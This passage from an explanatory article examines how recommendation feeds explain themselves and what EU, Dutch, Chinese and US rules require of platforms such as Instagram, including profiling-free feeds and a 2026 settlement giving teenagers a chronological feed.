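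If an advertiser targets people interested in both cooking and a rare illness, the explanation would mention only cooking, which is true but omits the reason most people would want to know. An advertiser could add a common interest on purpose to hide a sensitive one. Instagram's "From Running" label carries a similar risk. The post may well match an interest in running, but the ranker may have chosen that video because it features an argument. Andreou and colleagues could detect the omission because they had placed the ads themselves, but outsiders have no such way to know why a ranker chose a post.

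### What the law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them. Platforms must include the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several options, it must let users choose among them at any time, directly from the part of the service where the ranking happens.

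A general description satisfies these duties. Meta's public list of predictions for Explore is the kind of document Article 27 calls for, and it contains nothing about any particular user. The article does not require a platform to show people the interests it has inferred about them or let them edit those interests.

Article 38 applies only to the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of their recommenders must have at least one option that is not based on profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to assess things like a person's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of followed accounts can satisfy this article, but Your Algorithm can't, because the list itself is a profile.

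The article does not specify whether the choice has to last. After the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta in October 2025 to let users in the Netherlands choose a feed without profiling and to keep that choice when they reopen the app. Meta said it would appeal. More than a year later, Clubic reported that Instagram goes back to the algorithmic feed in France, so users in the two countries may have quite different controls under the same law.

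China's rules come closer to requiring an editable profile. Article 17 of its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, requires services to let users choose or delete the tags about their personal characteristics used for recommendation. Services must also offer either an option that doesn't use personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendations off.

A service could follow the wording of that last duty and change little, because the duty covers only tags, and deleting the tag "reality TV" doesn't change the user's embedding. A regulator who wanted deletion to have an effect would have to test the feed as well as the settings page.

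In the United States, the strongest duty comes from a lawsuit settlement and covers only teenagers. Meta settled with a coalition of state attorneys general in August 2026, without admitting liability. In December it began offering users aged 13 to 17 in most states a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, newest first. Parents who supervise an account can make this feed the default, and the teenager then needs their approval to switch back. Kentucky's attorney general pointed out that a court had refused to order a chronological feed at trial, according to Infobae's *Instagram dejará que los adolescentes desactiven el algoritmo* (2026).

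The settlement also requires Meta to offer the feed to each new teenage account within ten days of identifying it, and to repeat the offer every 90 days unless the teenager turns the reminders off. Meta can't preselect an answer. People have to look for most controls, so low usage may only mean that people haven't noticed them. If teenagers keep the algorithmic feed after several neutral offers, Social Media Today's view of what people want will be much more convincing. Adults who have asked for the same setting will have a better argument for getting it if many teenagers switch.
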